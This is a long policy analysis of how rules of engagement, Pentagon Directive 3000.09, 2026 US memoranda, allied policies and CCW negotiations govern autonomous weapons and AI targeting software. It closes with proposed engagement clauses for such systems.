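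ROE also help define an unintended engagement, which the directive is meant to prevent. Both the 2012 and 2023 definitions include civilian damage beyond what the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that "human operators" did not intend to target. The 2023 definition covers force "against" people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend to target. It therefore includes a missile that mistakenly dives at a bus and misses, which the 2012 definition arguably did not. Adding commanders makes sense because someone else may have chosen the target type before the operator launches the weapon.

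The same strike can therefore be an unintended engagement in one operation and not in another. Suppose one operation's ROE forbid any strike likely to harm civilians, while another's accept up to three civilian casualties if the law permits. A strike that injures two bystanders beside an enemy radar could count as unintended only in the first operation.

Engineers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" before the Pentagon fields a weapon, but commanders write the ROE for an operation afterward, sometimes many years later. Suppose one strike in ten injures a bystander. Testers who expected the looser rules might record no unintended engagements, while under the stricter rules the same weapon would have a rate of 10%.

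### What the public standing rules contain

In 2023 the Department of Defense released parts of the 140-page standing rules to John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of government records. The rules date from June 2005, more than seven years before the first Directive 3000.09, so they could not have taken it into account. They cite a 1996 directive on non-lethal weapons, so the drafters connected ROE to weapons policy where one existed.

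The readable pages mention autonomy only in passing. Before firing on an unidentified object in the air, American forces should consider whether it is a manned or unmanned aircraft. Information operations may disrupt an enemy's "automated decision-making" and should protect America's own. Neither passage concerns an American weapon that selects its own targets.

A general provision of the standing rules requires commanders at sea and in the air to use their best judgment about hostile intent because "no list of actions will, in all cases, define" it. An autonomous weapon has to work from a list of indicators or from a pattern it learned from examples. A force that let the weapon attack on hostile intent alone would be relying on the kind of list that the rules treat as insufficient.

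Commanders adapt the standing rules through numbered "supplemental measures". In a sample message, a task force troubled by crime requests measure 110, which would let it use riot control agents, including cayenne pepper spray. Because the American rules allow any lawful weapon by default, a commander would not normally have to make such a request to use an autonomous munition that the Pentagon had fielded.

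The reporting duties also favour leaving the rules unchanged. A commander at any level may tighten rules that the Secretary of Defense has approved, but must notify the Secretary of the restriction as soon as practicable. A commander who adds a 20-minute limit on jammed munitions, for example, would have to report it. This is probably a small burden, but it falls only on commanders who choose to be more cautious.

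A separate set of rules in the same document reverses the default by requiring the Secretary's permission for any weapon the rules do not approve. These rules cover most military tasks on land inside the United States, as well as security duties at American bases anywhere. An autonomous gun guarding the fence of an overseas base would need that permission, but the same gun on a combat mission outside the fence might not. The Pentagon has evidently chosen not to apply this requirement to combat abroad.

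All of this describes only public text. The censors withheld nearly all of the numbered measures, and the ROE for actual operations are largely classified. Even a message that pairs a measure's number with its meaning is at least Confidential. Commanders may therefore have received a rule on autonomous weapons even though no public one exists. The list has spare numbers, from 024 to 099, for further measures that only the Secretary can approve. The Pentagon could have used one to reserve approval of autonomous weapons without outsiders knowing, though nothing in the public documents obliges it to.

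### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

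Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, and several others fall outside the directive altogether. The table applies those provisions to examples.

| Example | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A munition that hunts any tank of a given model | Yes | Yes, twice |
| A missile that can engage only a ship its operator selected | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
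| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile attack | Yes | No |
| A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against approaching craft | Yes | No |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Yes | No, if its effects are non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| A program that chooses which computers to attack | No | No |
| A naval mine | No | No |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets | No | No |

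The directive's exemption for uncrewed boats is broader than its exemption for crewed ships, though one would expect it to be narrower because an empty boat can wait longer before firing. For a crewed ship, the exempt weapon must provide local defence against a time-critical attack or one meant to overwhelm the ship. The directive drops those conditions for an uncrewed boat. It still requires that an operator supervise the weapon and that the target be "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people, but an approaching speedboat probably counts as equipment even with a crew aboard.

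The cyber exclusion also leaves a substantial gap. A program that selected its own targets could cut power to a hospital without any review under this directive, although the law of war and other Pentagon policies on cyber operations would still apply.

The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. But the waiver covers only the review, so the weapon must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment and undergo testing.

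The most useful provisions for weapons already in service apply to combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or a field such as space. They must use each weapon in line with its design, testing, certification and approval. If a weapon was exempt from senior review, they must obtain that review before moving it into a role that requires it. For example, a commander could not use a gun approved for defending a ship to find and attack vehicles along a road without that review.

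The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must also set standards for collecting data after fielding. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring an engagement record, but the data are meant to show when a system needs more testing. A programme could meet the requirement by collecting samples, so an investigator might find no record of the strike under investigation.

### Why targeting software falls outside

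Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. For example, a program that recommends a target to a headquarters does not itself apply force.

The directive's coverage can seem arbitrary because it depends on where the software runs. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies possible targets, draws an operator's attention to them or ranks those the operator has selected. If a drone carries software that does this, the whole drone must meet the directive's standards for testing, training and controls, including the use of technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. If staff run the same software on a server and send the coordinates to a missile crew, the directive covers the missile but not the software, even though a strike on a misidentified building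 could be equally wrong in both cases.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be expanded to include any software agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if the agent only commands separate munitions. They point out that the existing definition already depends on what people do in an attack, not on what the system is made of. Their example is orchestration software, which combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once.

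That seems right for software that can launch an attack by itself. An officer who activates a network of sensors, software and drones has in effect released an autonomous weapon, even if no single drone chooses a target. A careful lawyer might reach the same result under the present text by treating the whole network as one weapon system. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also favours an update over a complete rewrite.

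Their proposal is less clear about systems such as Maven, the software that helps American planners find and rank targets. If an officer approves every strike, Maven does not engage targets without human intervention, so the proposed definition would still exclude it. Yet Bondar and Mande also say the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". That would include Maven and perhaps software that schedules ammunition deliveries. A narrower solution would keep the definition of a weapon and apply some of the directive's testing and training requirements to software that nominates targets.

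The question has become more urgent because, according to CSIS, the deputy secretary made Maven a programme of record in March 2026, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. According to Bloomberg's account of the Minab school strike, staff relied too heavily on Maven to catch outdated intelligence.

### Did the January memorandum change the rule on human judgment?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs the military to become an "AI-first" force. Suppliers should deliver new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat the risks of moving slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

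On paper, the requirement for human judgment over force survived the January memorandum. Human Rights Watch has suggested that the memorandum altered the requirement, but the public text does not directly support that reading. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, although a classified annex might. Five months later the president ordered an update to the directive, which he would hardly have done if the memorandum had already replaced it.

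The organisation has better grounds for concern about the provisions around the requirement. The memorandum creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, and lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board could arguably waive parts of it. The under secretary for research sets up the board and is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The same official would have to both enforce a safeguard and remove obstacles to speed. Under the directive, the deputy secretary decides on waivers of the review, and the memorandum does not explain how the board's power fits with this.

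The 2026 memorandum also redefines "responsible AI". Under the department's 2020 principle, personnel should exercise judgment and care. The memorandum's passage is instead about avoiding ideological "tuning" and about models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. The memorandum also orders officials to align all existing AI policy guidance with it. Directive 3000.09 relies on some of that guidance, including the department's Responsible AI strategy, so the directive's practical requirements could weaken without anyone amending it.

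Fast model updates are also a problem for ROE. If the supplier updates its model monthly, a headquarters could use six different models during a six-month operation. Directive 3000.09 does not require the military to retest software that only recommends targets. An officer's permission to rely on the software might therefore be based on the performance of a model that the supplier has since replaced. The September instruction on software records, as MeriTalk describes it, does not specify whether the officer's permission should lapse.

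One of the memorandum's seven lead projects, Agent Network, may test the boundary of the directive. It is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The term "decision support" fits an agent that only passes options to an officer, but it is hard to apply to one that also orders the launch.

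### The targeting publication and the president's order

In April 2026 the military revised its joint publication on targeting, the doctrine that staffs use to find, vet and approve targets. The public knows of the revision through Bloomberg's reporting, so claims about its wording deserve caution. The publication may be the most relevant of these documents to decision-support software, because targeting staff use it every day. But such doctrine describes how staff should work and does not authorize attacks. A commander could not easily punish someone for ignoring even a strong passage on checking an AI system's recommendations unless ROE or another order supported that passage.

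President Trump then signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum ordered an updated version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update must produce AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention ROE or require the updated directive to keep the phrase about human judgment.

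The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December no new directive was public, so the January 2023 edition remained the latest available text. A delay seems more likely than a secret replacement, since several offices would have to agree on the definitions and the Pentagon made both the 2012 and 2023 editions public. Still, the Pentagon may have finished a version that it has not released, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

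Annual review suits technology that changes this quickly, but it could also make the rules less stable. Training a force takes time, and a commander whose operators learned one definition of an autonomous weapon might have to teach them another a year later. The text need not change at every review, however, and about ten years passed between the first two editions.

NSPM-11 also has a section on accountability, under which commanders and agency heads remain accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The section does not mention mistaken attacks or civilians abroad. Other military law covers those, as earlier sections described, but the memorandum adds nothing to it.

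Another provision, which could help with traceability, requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that government personnel depend on without federal knowledge and approval. In the earlier supply-truck example, this would stop a vendor from changing the munition's target profile overnight without telling the government. But an official in Washington could still approve the change and never inform the brigade.

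### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command would build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them across the armed forces, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology.

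The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memorandum of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

Accounts differ on how much the new combatant command needs from Congress. Vincent writes that such a command requires statutory authorisation. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, argues that the president can create the command under existing law and then notify Congress, but may need new legislation for the planned budget and purchasing powers. The firm cites the relevant statute, and the November memorandum seems to fit its view, since the Secretary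 could delegate "available authorities" if Congress does not act.

This command's importance for ROE depends mainly on whether it will use weapons or only supply them. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about building and sustaining uncrewed systems cheaply and at scale. If it only supplies them, regional commanders will continue to decide how to use them. A new headquarters that knew every system's test history could help those commanders draft limits, but the mission statement does not assign it that job. The statement also measures success partly by "winning the cost exchange", which favors cheap weapons in large numbers. The missing rules matter more at that scale, because one bad target profile could affect thousands of munitions.

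### Should a contract or an order set the limits?

The January memorandum also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. In February this policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted its contract to keep prohibiting the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and blacklisted the company as a supplier. According to a C4ISRNET headline at the start of October, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting.

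The government's power to drop a supplier is separate from whether the restriction on weapons was good. That restriction resembled a rule of engagement because it forbade a use of force that the law might allow, and the dispute was partly about who may write such rules.

The government argues that the chain of command should set limits on lawful force. Officials and commanders know the operation, answer for the result and can change an order within hours. A company cannot see the battlefield, and renegotiating a contract takes longer. If a headquarters used models from five suppliers, its staff might have to follow five private sets of limits as well as the ROE. NSPM-11, the White House policy, now goes further than the January memorandum. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which a mission depends. They must also seek to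 end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to the law and to waivers of up to a year.

A defender of Anthropic can reply that suppliers know best where their products fail, and the company argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" also permits much that ROE usually forbid. The supplier cannot see classified ROE, so it cannot confirm that they set a stricter limit. A contract is the only limit it can be sure of, although it might struggle to detect a breach on a classified network. A company is also normally free to sell a product for some purposes and not others.

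Separating limits based on reliability from limits based on policy would make much of the disagreement easier to settle. If a supplier has tested a model for summarising reports but never for choosing targets, that is a limit based on reliability, and the military should act on it whoever writes the contract. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 already requires commanders to stay within a system's testing and certification, so the supplier's warning could become an order under that rule. If later tests showed that the model chose targets well, keeping the ban would be a policy judgment, which elected officials have a stronger claim to make than a company does.

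The government's argument is therefore the better one in principle, but it depends on commanders having orders that set suitable limits. The public ROE set none for autonomous weapons. If the classified rules set none either, removing the contract term leaves only the law and a general duty of judgment and care. The Pentagon could considerably weaken the case for private restrictions by publishing even a short rule on who must approve such weapons.

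The company's contract term banning fully autonomous weapons would also have missed a large part of the problem. Whatever Claude's exact role inside Maven, people still approved the strikes, so the ban would not have applied. The Pentagon's directive had the same gap.

### The gaps, document by document

The later documents in the table add speed, central control and deadlines to the earlier ones. None of their public texts assigns anyone to write ROE for autonomous weapons.

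| Document | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023), on use | Users must follow applicable ROE | A duty to write ROE for the weapon, and a duty to keep a record of each attack |
| Directive 3000.09, on senior review | Two approvals for most autonomous weapons | Review of supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft, even if no attack is urgent |
| Directive 3000.09, on waivers | The deputy secretary may waive senior review in urgent cases | A definition of urgency and an expiry date |
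| Directive 3000.09, on scope | Standards for weapons, including semi-autonomous ones | Decision-support software, cyber capabilities and mines |
| Standing Rules of Engagement (2005), public part | Any lawful weapon is available unless someone restricts it | A level of command that must approve autonomous weapons, and a way to apply hostile intent to a machine |
| AI memorandum of January 2026 | New models within 30 days, and contracts for any lawful use | Any mention of human judgment, and a rule on whether permission survives a model update |
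| Joint targeting publication, revised April 2026 | Doctrine for finding, vetting and approving targets | A released text in which outsiders could check what it requires of staff who use AI |
| NSPM-11 of June 2026 | A new Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, then annual reviews | Any mention of ROE, or of accountability for mistaken attacks |
| Updated Directive 3000.09, due 3 September 2026 | Unknown | A public text, as of early December 2026 |
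| Autonomous Warfare Command memorandum of November 2026 | A mission to build and sustain uncrewed systems, and a timetable | A role in drafting or advising on ROE, at least in the published mission |

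## What other militaries and the Geneva talks require and leave out

Allied and international texts fill few of the gaps in American doctrine. Most repeat the same general commitments to human judgment and responsibility, and leave each state to turn them into orders. In a coalition, one country's software may find a target for another country's weapon, so two sets of orders can apply to the same strike. States meeting in Geneva have discussed limits that would work as rules of engagement, but in November 2026 they put off deciding whether the instrument they are developing will be legally binding.

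### NATO, Britain and Australia

NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in July 2024, has six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. On responsibility, the allies commit to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility. On governability, they want people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not mention ROE, although the alliance has its own ROE document, MC 362/1. The principles are political commitments, so a member that ignored them would face criticism but no legal penalty.

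Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, dates from November 2024 and applies to the ministry's own personnel. According to The Cove, the Australian Army site, the directive's standard is "appropriate human oversight", which does not specify a level of command, a time or an area. British drafters take their ROE from a separate, largely secret compendium, JSP 398, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has turned the oversight standard into an order.

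Britain reportedly debated in 2026 whether to drop the requirement that humans choose targets. The Ministry of Defence already accepts setting a weapon's parameters as a form of control, so dropping the requirement might change little for a munition that searches an area. It would matter more for a headquarters where officers approve each target by name.

The British delegate in Geneva has taken a similarly broad view of control. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, the delegate argues that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. On this view, a timer or a boundary check counts as control if a person has judged what limits the attack needs.

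Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, to follow values-based principles and to have proportionate controls. It also commits the department to weapons reviews under Article 36. An article on The Cove points out that published Australian doctrine still has no standard for a commander who acts on a target recommended by AI, although the department is reviewing that doctrine. The article argues that, in practice, Australians deployed with a partner work to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. If so, a foreign software team may be deciding matters that Australia ought to settle in its own ROE.

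### China and Russia

China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper appears to require all five features together, so almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the category. An acceptable weapon always stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. A loitering munition that loses its link for 20 minutes seems to fit neither description.

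Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought these weapons could reduce harm. He called human control important for compliance but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, so a Russian commander could satisfy that position with almost any procedure.

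| Text or statement | Whom it binds | What it gives a drafter of ROE | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | Members, politically | General aims, with no mention of ROE | Whether a member has a matching national policy |
| JSP 936 (2024) | British defence personnel | A standard of oversight without figures | Internal approvals, if the ministry opens them |
| Australian Defence AI Policy (2026) | Australian defence personnel | Principles, but no operational standard yet | Whether a legal review took place |
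| Chinese working paper (2022) | Nobody, as a negotiating position | Two categories, with many weapons in neither | Whether people can stop the weapon |
| Russian statement (2026) | Nobody, as a negotiating position | Free choice of method, with no mention of ROE | Almost nothing |

### When one ally finds the target and another attacks it

National caveats are limits that a state places on its own forces within a coalition. A coalition commander can assign tasks to those forces, but their government keeps the final say. In NATO's 2011 air campaign over Libya, for example, Dutch F-16s patrolled the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets. Planners knew this in advance and assigned the bombing to other states. At the coalition headquarters, many states also post an officer, often called the red card holder, who can refuse a task on the state's behalf.

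The system works when planners assign each task to a particular country's unit and someone from that country has time to refuse, but a shared sensor network can prevent both.

Suppose country A's drones feed a program that looks for army trucks. A's rules require an analyst to confirm each truck before A's artillery fires. Country B's rules let its munitions attack any target that the two countries' shared network reports as identified. A's program sends its detections straight to the network, and one of B's munitions dives on a truck. B assumes A has checked the target, but A's rule applies only when A fires, so its analyst has not looked at it. B has therefore attacked a truck that nobody checked, although both countries followed their own rules.

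The program's settings may make the problem worse, because engineers can tolerate many false alarms if an analyst will remove them. Suppose it performs like the classifier in the earlier example, which flagged 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. If A's analysts reject nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the real targets, about 91% of the remaining targets are military. B's munitions receive the unfiltered list, where only 49% of the targets are military.

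A caveat about weapons may also fail to cover data. If country A forbids its forces to attack people with autonomous weapons, but its radar helps country B's munitions do so, A could ask B not to use A's data in such attacks. But networks often merge several countries' readings into one track, and B's software cannot apply the restriction unless it stays attached to the data. Removing A's readings might also make the track less accurate, which could endanger bystanders. And A would have to disclose part of its ROE to allies so that their software could apply the restriction.

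International law helps only partly. A state that knowingly assists another state's unlawful act can be responsible for that assistance, but only if the act would also be unlawful for the assisting state. If state A assisted a strike by state B, and only A had joined a treaty banning the weapon used, the strike might not break any rule that bound B. Whether A had acted unlawfully would then depend on whether the treaty also prohibited assistance.

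The difficulty remains even when a person approves the strike. In a vignette in The Cove, an Australian commander receives a target from a partner's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff have watched the target's pattern of life for 16 hours, but the commander has 90 seconds to decide and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander finds no procedure for determining whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, so the commander invents one.

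The article proposes a five-question script for the legal officer. One question is whether Australian ROE authorise the strike, regardless of the partner's standard. Australian orders do bind the commander, but the answer provides no evidence about the target. For that, it is more useful to ask whether the commander can identify the target as lawful from the verification Australia holds, without the AI. Nobody can repeat 16 hours of surveillance in 90 seconds, so the answer will sometimes be no. If a caveat required refusal in those cases, the coalition would lose some real targets, but it would prevent the two countries from each relying on a check that neither had made.

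### What the expert group adopted in September

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties asked a group of governmental experts to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, although the final talks ran past midnight.

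The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the adopted elements for the United Nations preparatory meeting a few days later. They comprise:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons;
- the application of humanitarian law to them, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement of control and human judgment, with measures for exercising it;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life;
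- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The characterisation affects which weapons a special ROE clause would cover. In a transcribed UN session hours before adoption, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so a drone with an autonomous mode could count even if it was designed mainly for piloted attacks. He also read "specific group of targets" much as the Pentagon does, to include a formation that the attackers have identified but not a class of targets. Allies could therefore probably agree on which weapons need a special clause even if they disagreed about its content.

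An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. That wording could help with sensor networks, because country A's recognition software and country B's munition might together count as one autonomous weapon, even though neither would alone. The wording would not settle which country had to authorise the combination.

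Several elements discussed in 2026 could become ROE clauses. The table draws on the chair's summary, the final week's debate and the July draft that the ICRC discussed in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). States changed the July draft considerably before adopting it, so its wording shows what they considered but not necessarily what they accepted.

| Element | Where it appears | What a drafter would still have to decide |
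|---|---|---|
| Control and human judgment | Adopted elements | Who exercises it, and when |
| Effects that users can anticipate | July draft, as a ban on use if they cannot anticipate and limit the effects. The adopted elements require people to be able to understand anticipated effects. | Who makes the assessment, and how long it stays valid |
| Limits on target types | Measures under debate in the final week | Which types, and which exclusions |
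| Limits on area and duration | Measures under debate in the final week | The number of square kilometres and minutes |
| A cap on engagements | An earlier draft. The ICRC and several states asked to restore it. | The number, and whether it covers one weapon or the whole operation |
| Testing in realistic and variable surroundings | July draft | How closely an attack must match the test conditions |
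| Traceability and explainability | July draft. Negotiators deleted both terms before adoption. | Which records to keep, and who may see them |

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version lost, along with traceability, its references to predictability, reliability, ethics, and weapons' design and development. Its legal scope also narrowed from international law in general to IHL. The report attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation, but Austria's delegate also complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

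The removal of traceability is odd for the United States, which has its own traceability principle for military AI. American negotiators may have objected less to keeping records than to an international text requiring it. The adopted elements contain no express traceability requirement that a drafter could cite in support of an engagement record.

### Are the limits compulsory?

In the debate transcribed in the United Nations record, states disagreed more about whether every attack needs limits than about what those limits should cover. The ICRC conceded that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. It argued that people must control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, a position fairly close to the British delegate's. But it insisted that all the measures were necessary for every autonomous weapon, though their details could vary. Canada replied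 that the measures depend on context and are neither existing nor cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

The ICRC's version would be much more useful in ROE. If an order states only that an operator "can" limit the search time, it still allows an unlimited search, and nobody could discipline the operator for choosing one. Canada is right that a gun defending a ship and a munition searching a valley need different limits. A drafter can allow for this by requiring every authorisation to include time and area limits and letting the commander choose the figures.

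Singapore raised a practical objection to a stronger proposal, which would require that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. An air-defence crew may have only seconds to react. The objection is sound for that case, but it does not justify dropping the requirement for a drone that searches for an hour.

Even NATO members that agree on the text can disagree about its effect. In the United Nations session before adoption, Türkiye put on record its view that the elements create no new obligations, do not require constant human control, and permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. It also noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it would conduct legal reviews only as its own obligations require. A coalition that copied the Geneva wording into its ROE without adding detail would probably inherit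 these disagreements.

### The November mandate

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished in the early hours of the 21st. It gave a group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

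Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed going further, with formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to Khaama Press, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it.

Published counts of support differ because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the treaty's parties. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, but a state could vote for it without committing itself to a particular ban. Ukraine, which has more experience with armed drones than almost any other country, was among the states that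 supported or would accept a CCW protocol, according to LB.ua's account of The Guardian's reporting.

The mandate is better than another open-ended discussion because it has a product and a deadline. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. Still, the mandate cannot help a commander who needs rules in 2027. Even if experts agree on a protocol at the end of 2028, it would not take effect until six months after 20 states accept it, and parties to the CCW could decline to join it.

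### Treaty or guidance?

The ICRC doubts that users can assess every strike beforehand, and it argues in its August paper that the draft elements mostly restated IHL. It wants states to add the two limits described earlier: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that all others may target only objects that are military by nature. Each limit could be written as a short ROE prohibition that an operator could understand and a prosecutor could use.

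The ICRC's reasons also extend beyond battlefield law. Police might acquire anti-personnel weapons that armies had developed, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might copy or modify these weapons. Austria adds that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, which is a fairly concrete worry for allies because of the problem of shared targets.

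The United States and Russia reply that existing law is sufficient. They prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States sought flexibility even in the non-binding September text, particularly on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. IHL already covers every weapon, including those nobody foresaw when states wrote it. A state can also revise its guidance as technology changes, whereas amending a treaty can take years. A defender of this position could add that compliance with binding rules would be hard to verify. A drone that requires a pilot's approval one day could choose its own targets the next, after a software change that no inspector could see from outside.

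Guidance can also be more specific than a treaty that many states must accept. According to the event descriptions in UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute has prepared a field manual for states, with realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air and legal questions for each. Lawyers could use those scenarios now to test draft ROE.

The main non-binding political text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and Australia, but not China or Russia. It calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, auditable documentation, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

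The declaration's most useful addition is that it covers military AI generally, including decision-support software such as systems that rank targets, while the Geneva talks concern lethal autonomous weapons. It would therefore apply to A's truck-finding program even if nobody counted it as part of a weapon. But the declaration does not require states to write ROE, set limits on an attack or keep an engagement record, and it gives states no way to inspect one another's compliance.

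The American argument is strongest against a treaty that would only repeat IHL, because such a treaty would add little to what drafters must already follow. The argument is weaker against the two bans the ICRC would add, because they are not in existing law or most national guidance. Verification would be difficult, as it is for many rules of war, but a ban on a whole class of targets is easier to investigate after an attack than a duty to exercise judgment.

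A treaty without the main military powers would still affect coalitions that include them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent, since many NATO members joined it and the United States did not. Article 21 lets parties operate alongside states that use cluster munitions, but a party may not expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is within its exclusive control. Allies could write a similar rule for autonomous weapons, but they would have to decide whether automatically sending a target to another country's munition counts as a request, a question the 2008 drafters had less reason to consider.

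## The clauses rules of engagement need for autonomous systems

National doctrine and the Geneva texts do not give drafters rules that an operator could follow. Three proposals come closer, each written for a different level of command. Vestner's Lieber Institute article lists what ROE could regulate. CNAS published seven principles by Robert Work for commanders who use autonomous weapons in combat. An article on The Cove contains draft procedures for the small teams that process targets.

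### Three proposals

Vestner proposes the widest range of clauses. Besides covering zones, reporting and legal advice, his ROE could list the tasks a system may perform, set time checks, and specify whether an operator controls the system directly, shares control with it or only supervises it. He also points to a useful feature of existing ROE, a letter of authority that sets out which level of command may change which limit. But he offers no sample wording or figures and does not discuss link loss, surrender or records.

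Under Work's principles, only people may start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and they cannot transfer responsibility for it to a machine. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Once a person has started the attack, the weapon may complete it by itself within authorised limits of space and time. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not working as intended and investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants. Work lists causes for investigators to consider, from poor training to enemy hacking.

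A commander could meet Work's standard too easily. Work considers a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack enough to satisfy the requirement for human judgment. He requires limits but does not specify who sets them or how wide they may be, so a commander could authorise a six-hour search of a whole district and claim to have had sufficient information. The principles also don't address software updates.

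The Cove article has the only proposals that a unit could try right away. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item before approving. In another, staff flag a recommendation if the training data came from a partner or the model has recently changed. The strike can still go ahead, but it requires fuller records. The article also proposes a second officer's approval for riskier strikes, the legal script discussed earlier, and a review after each strike.

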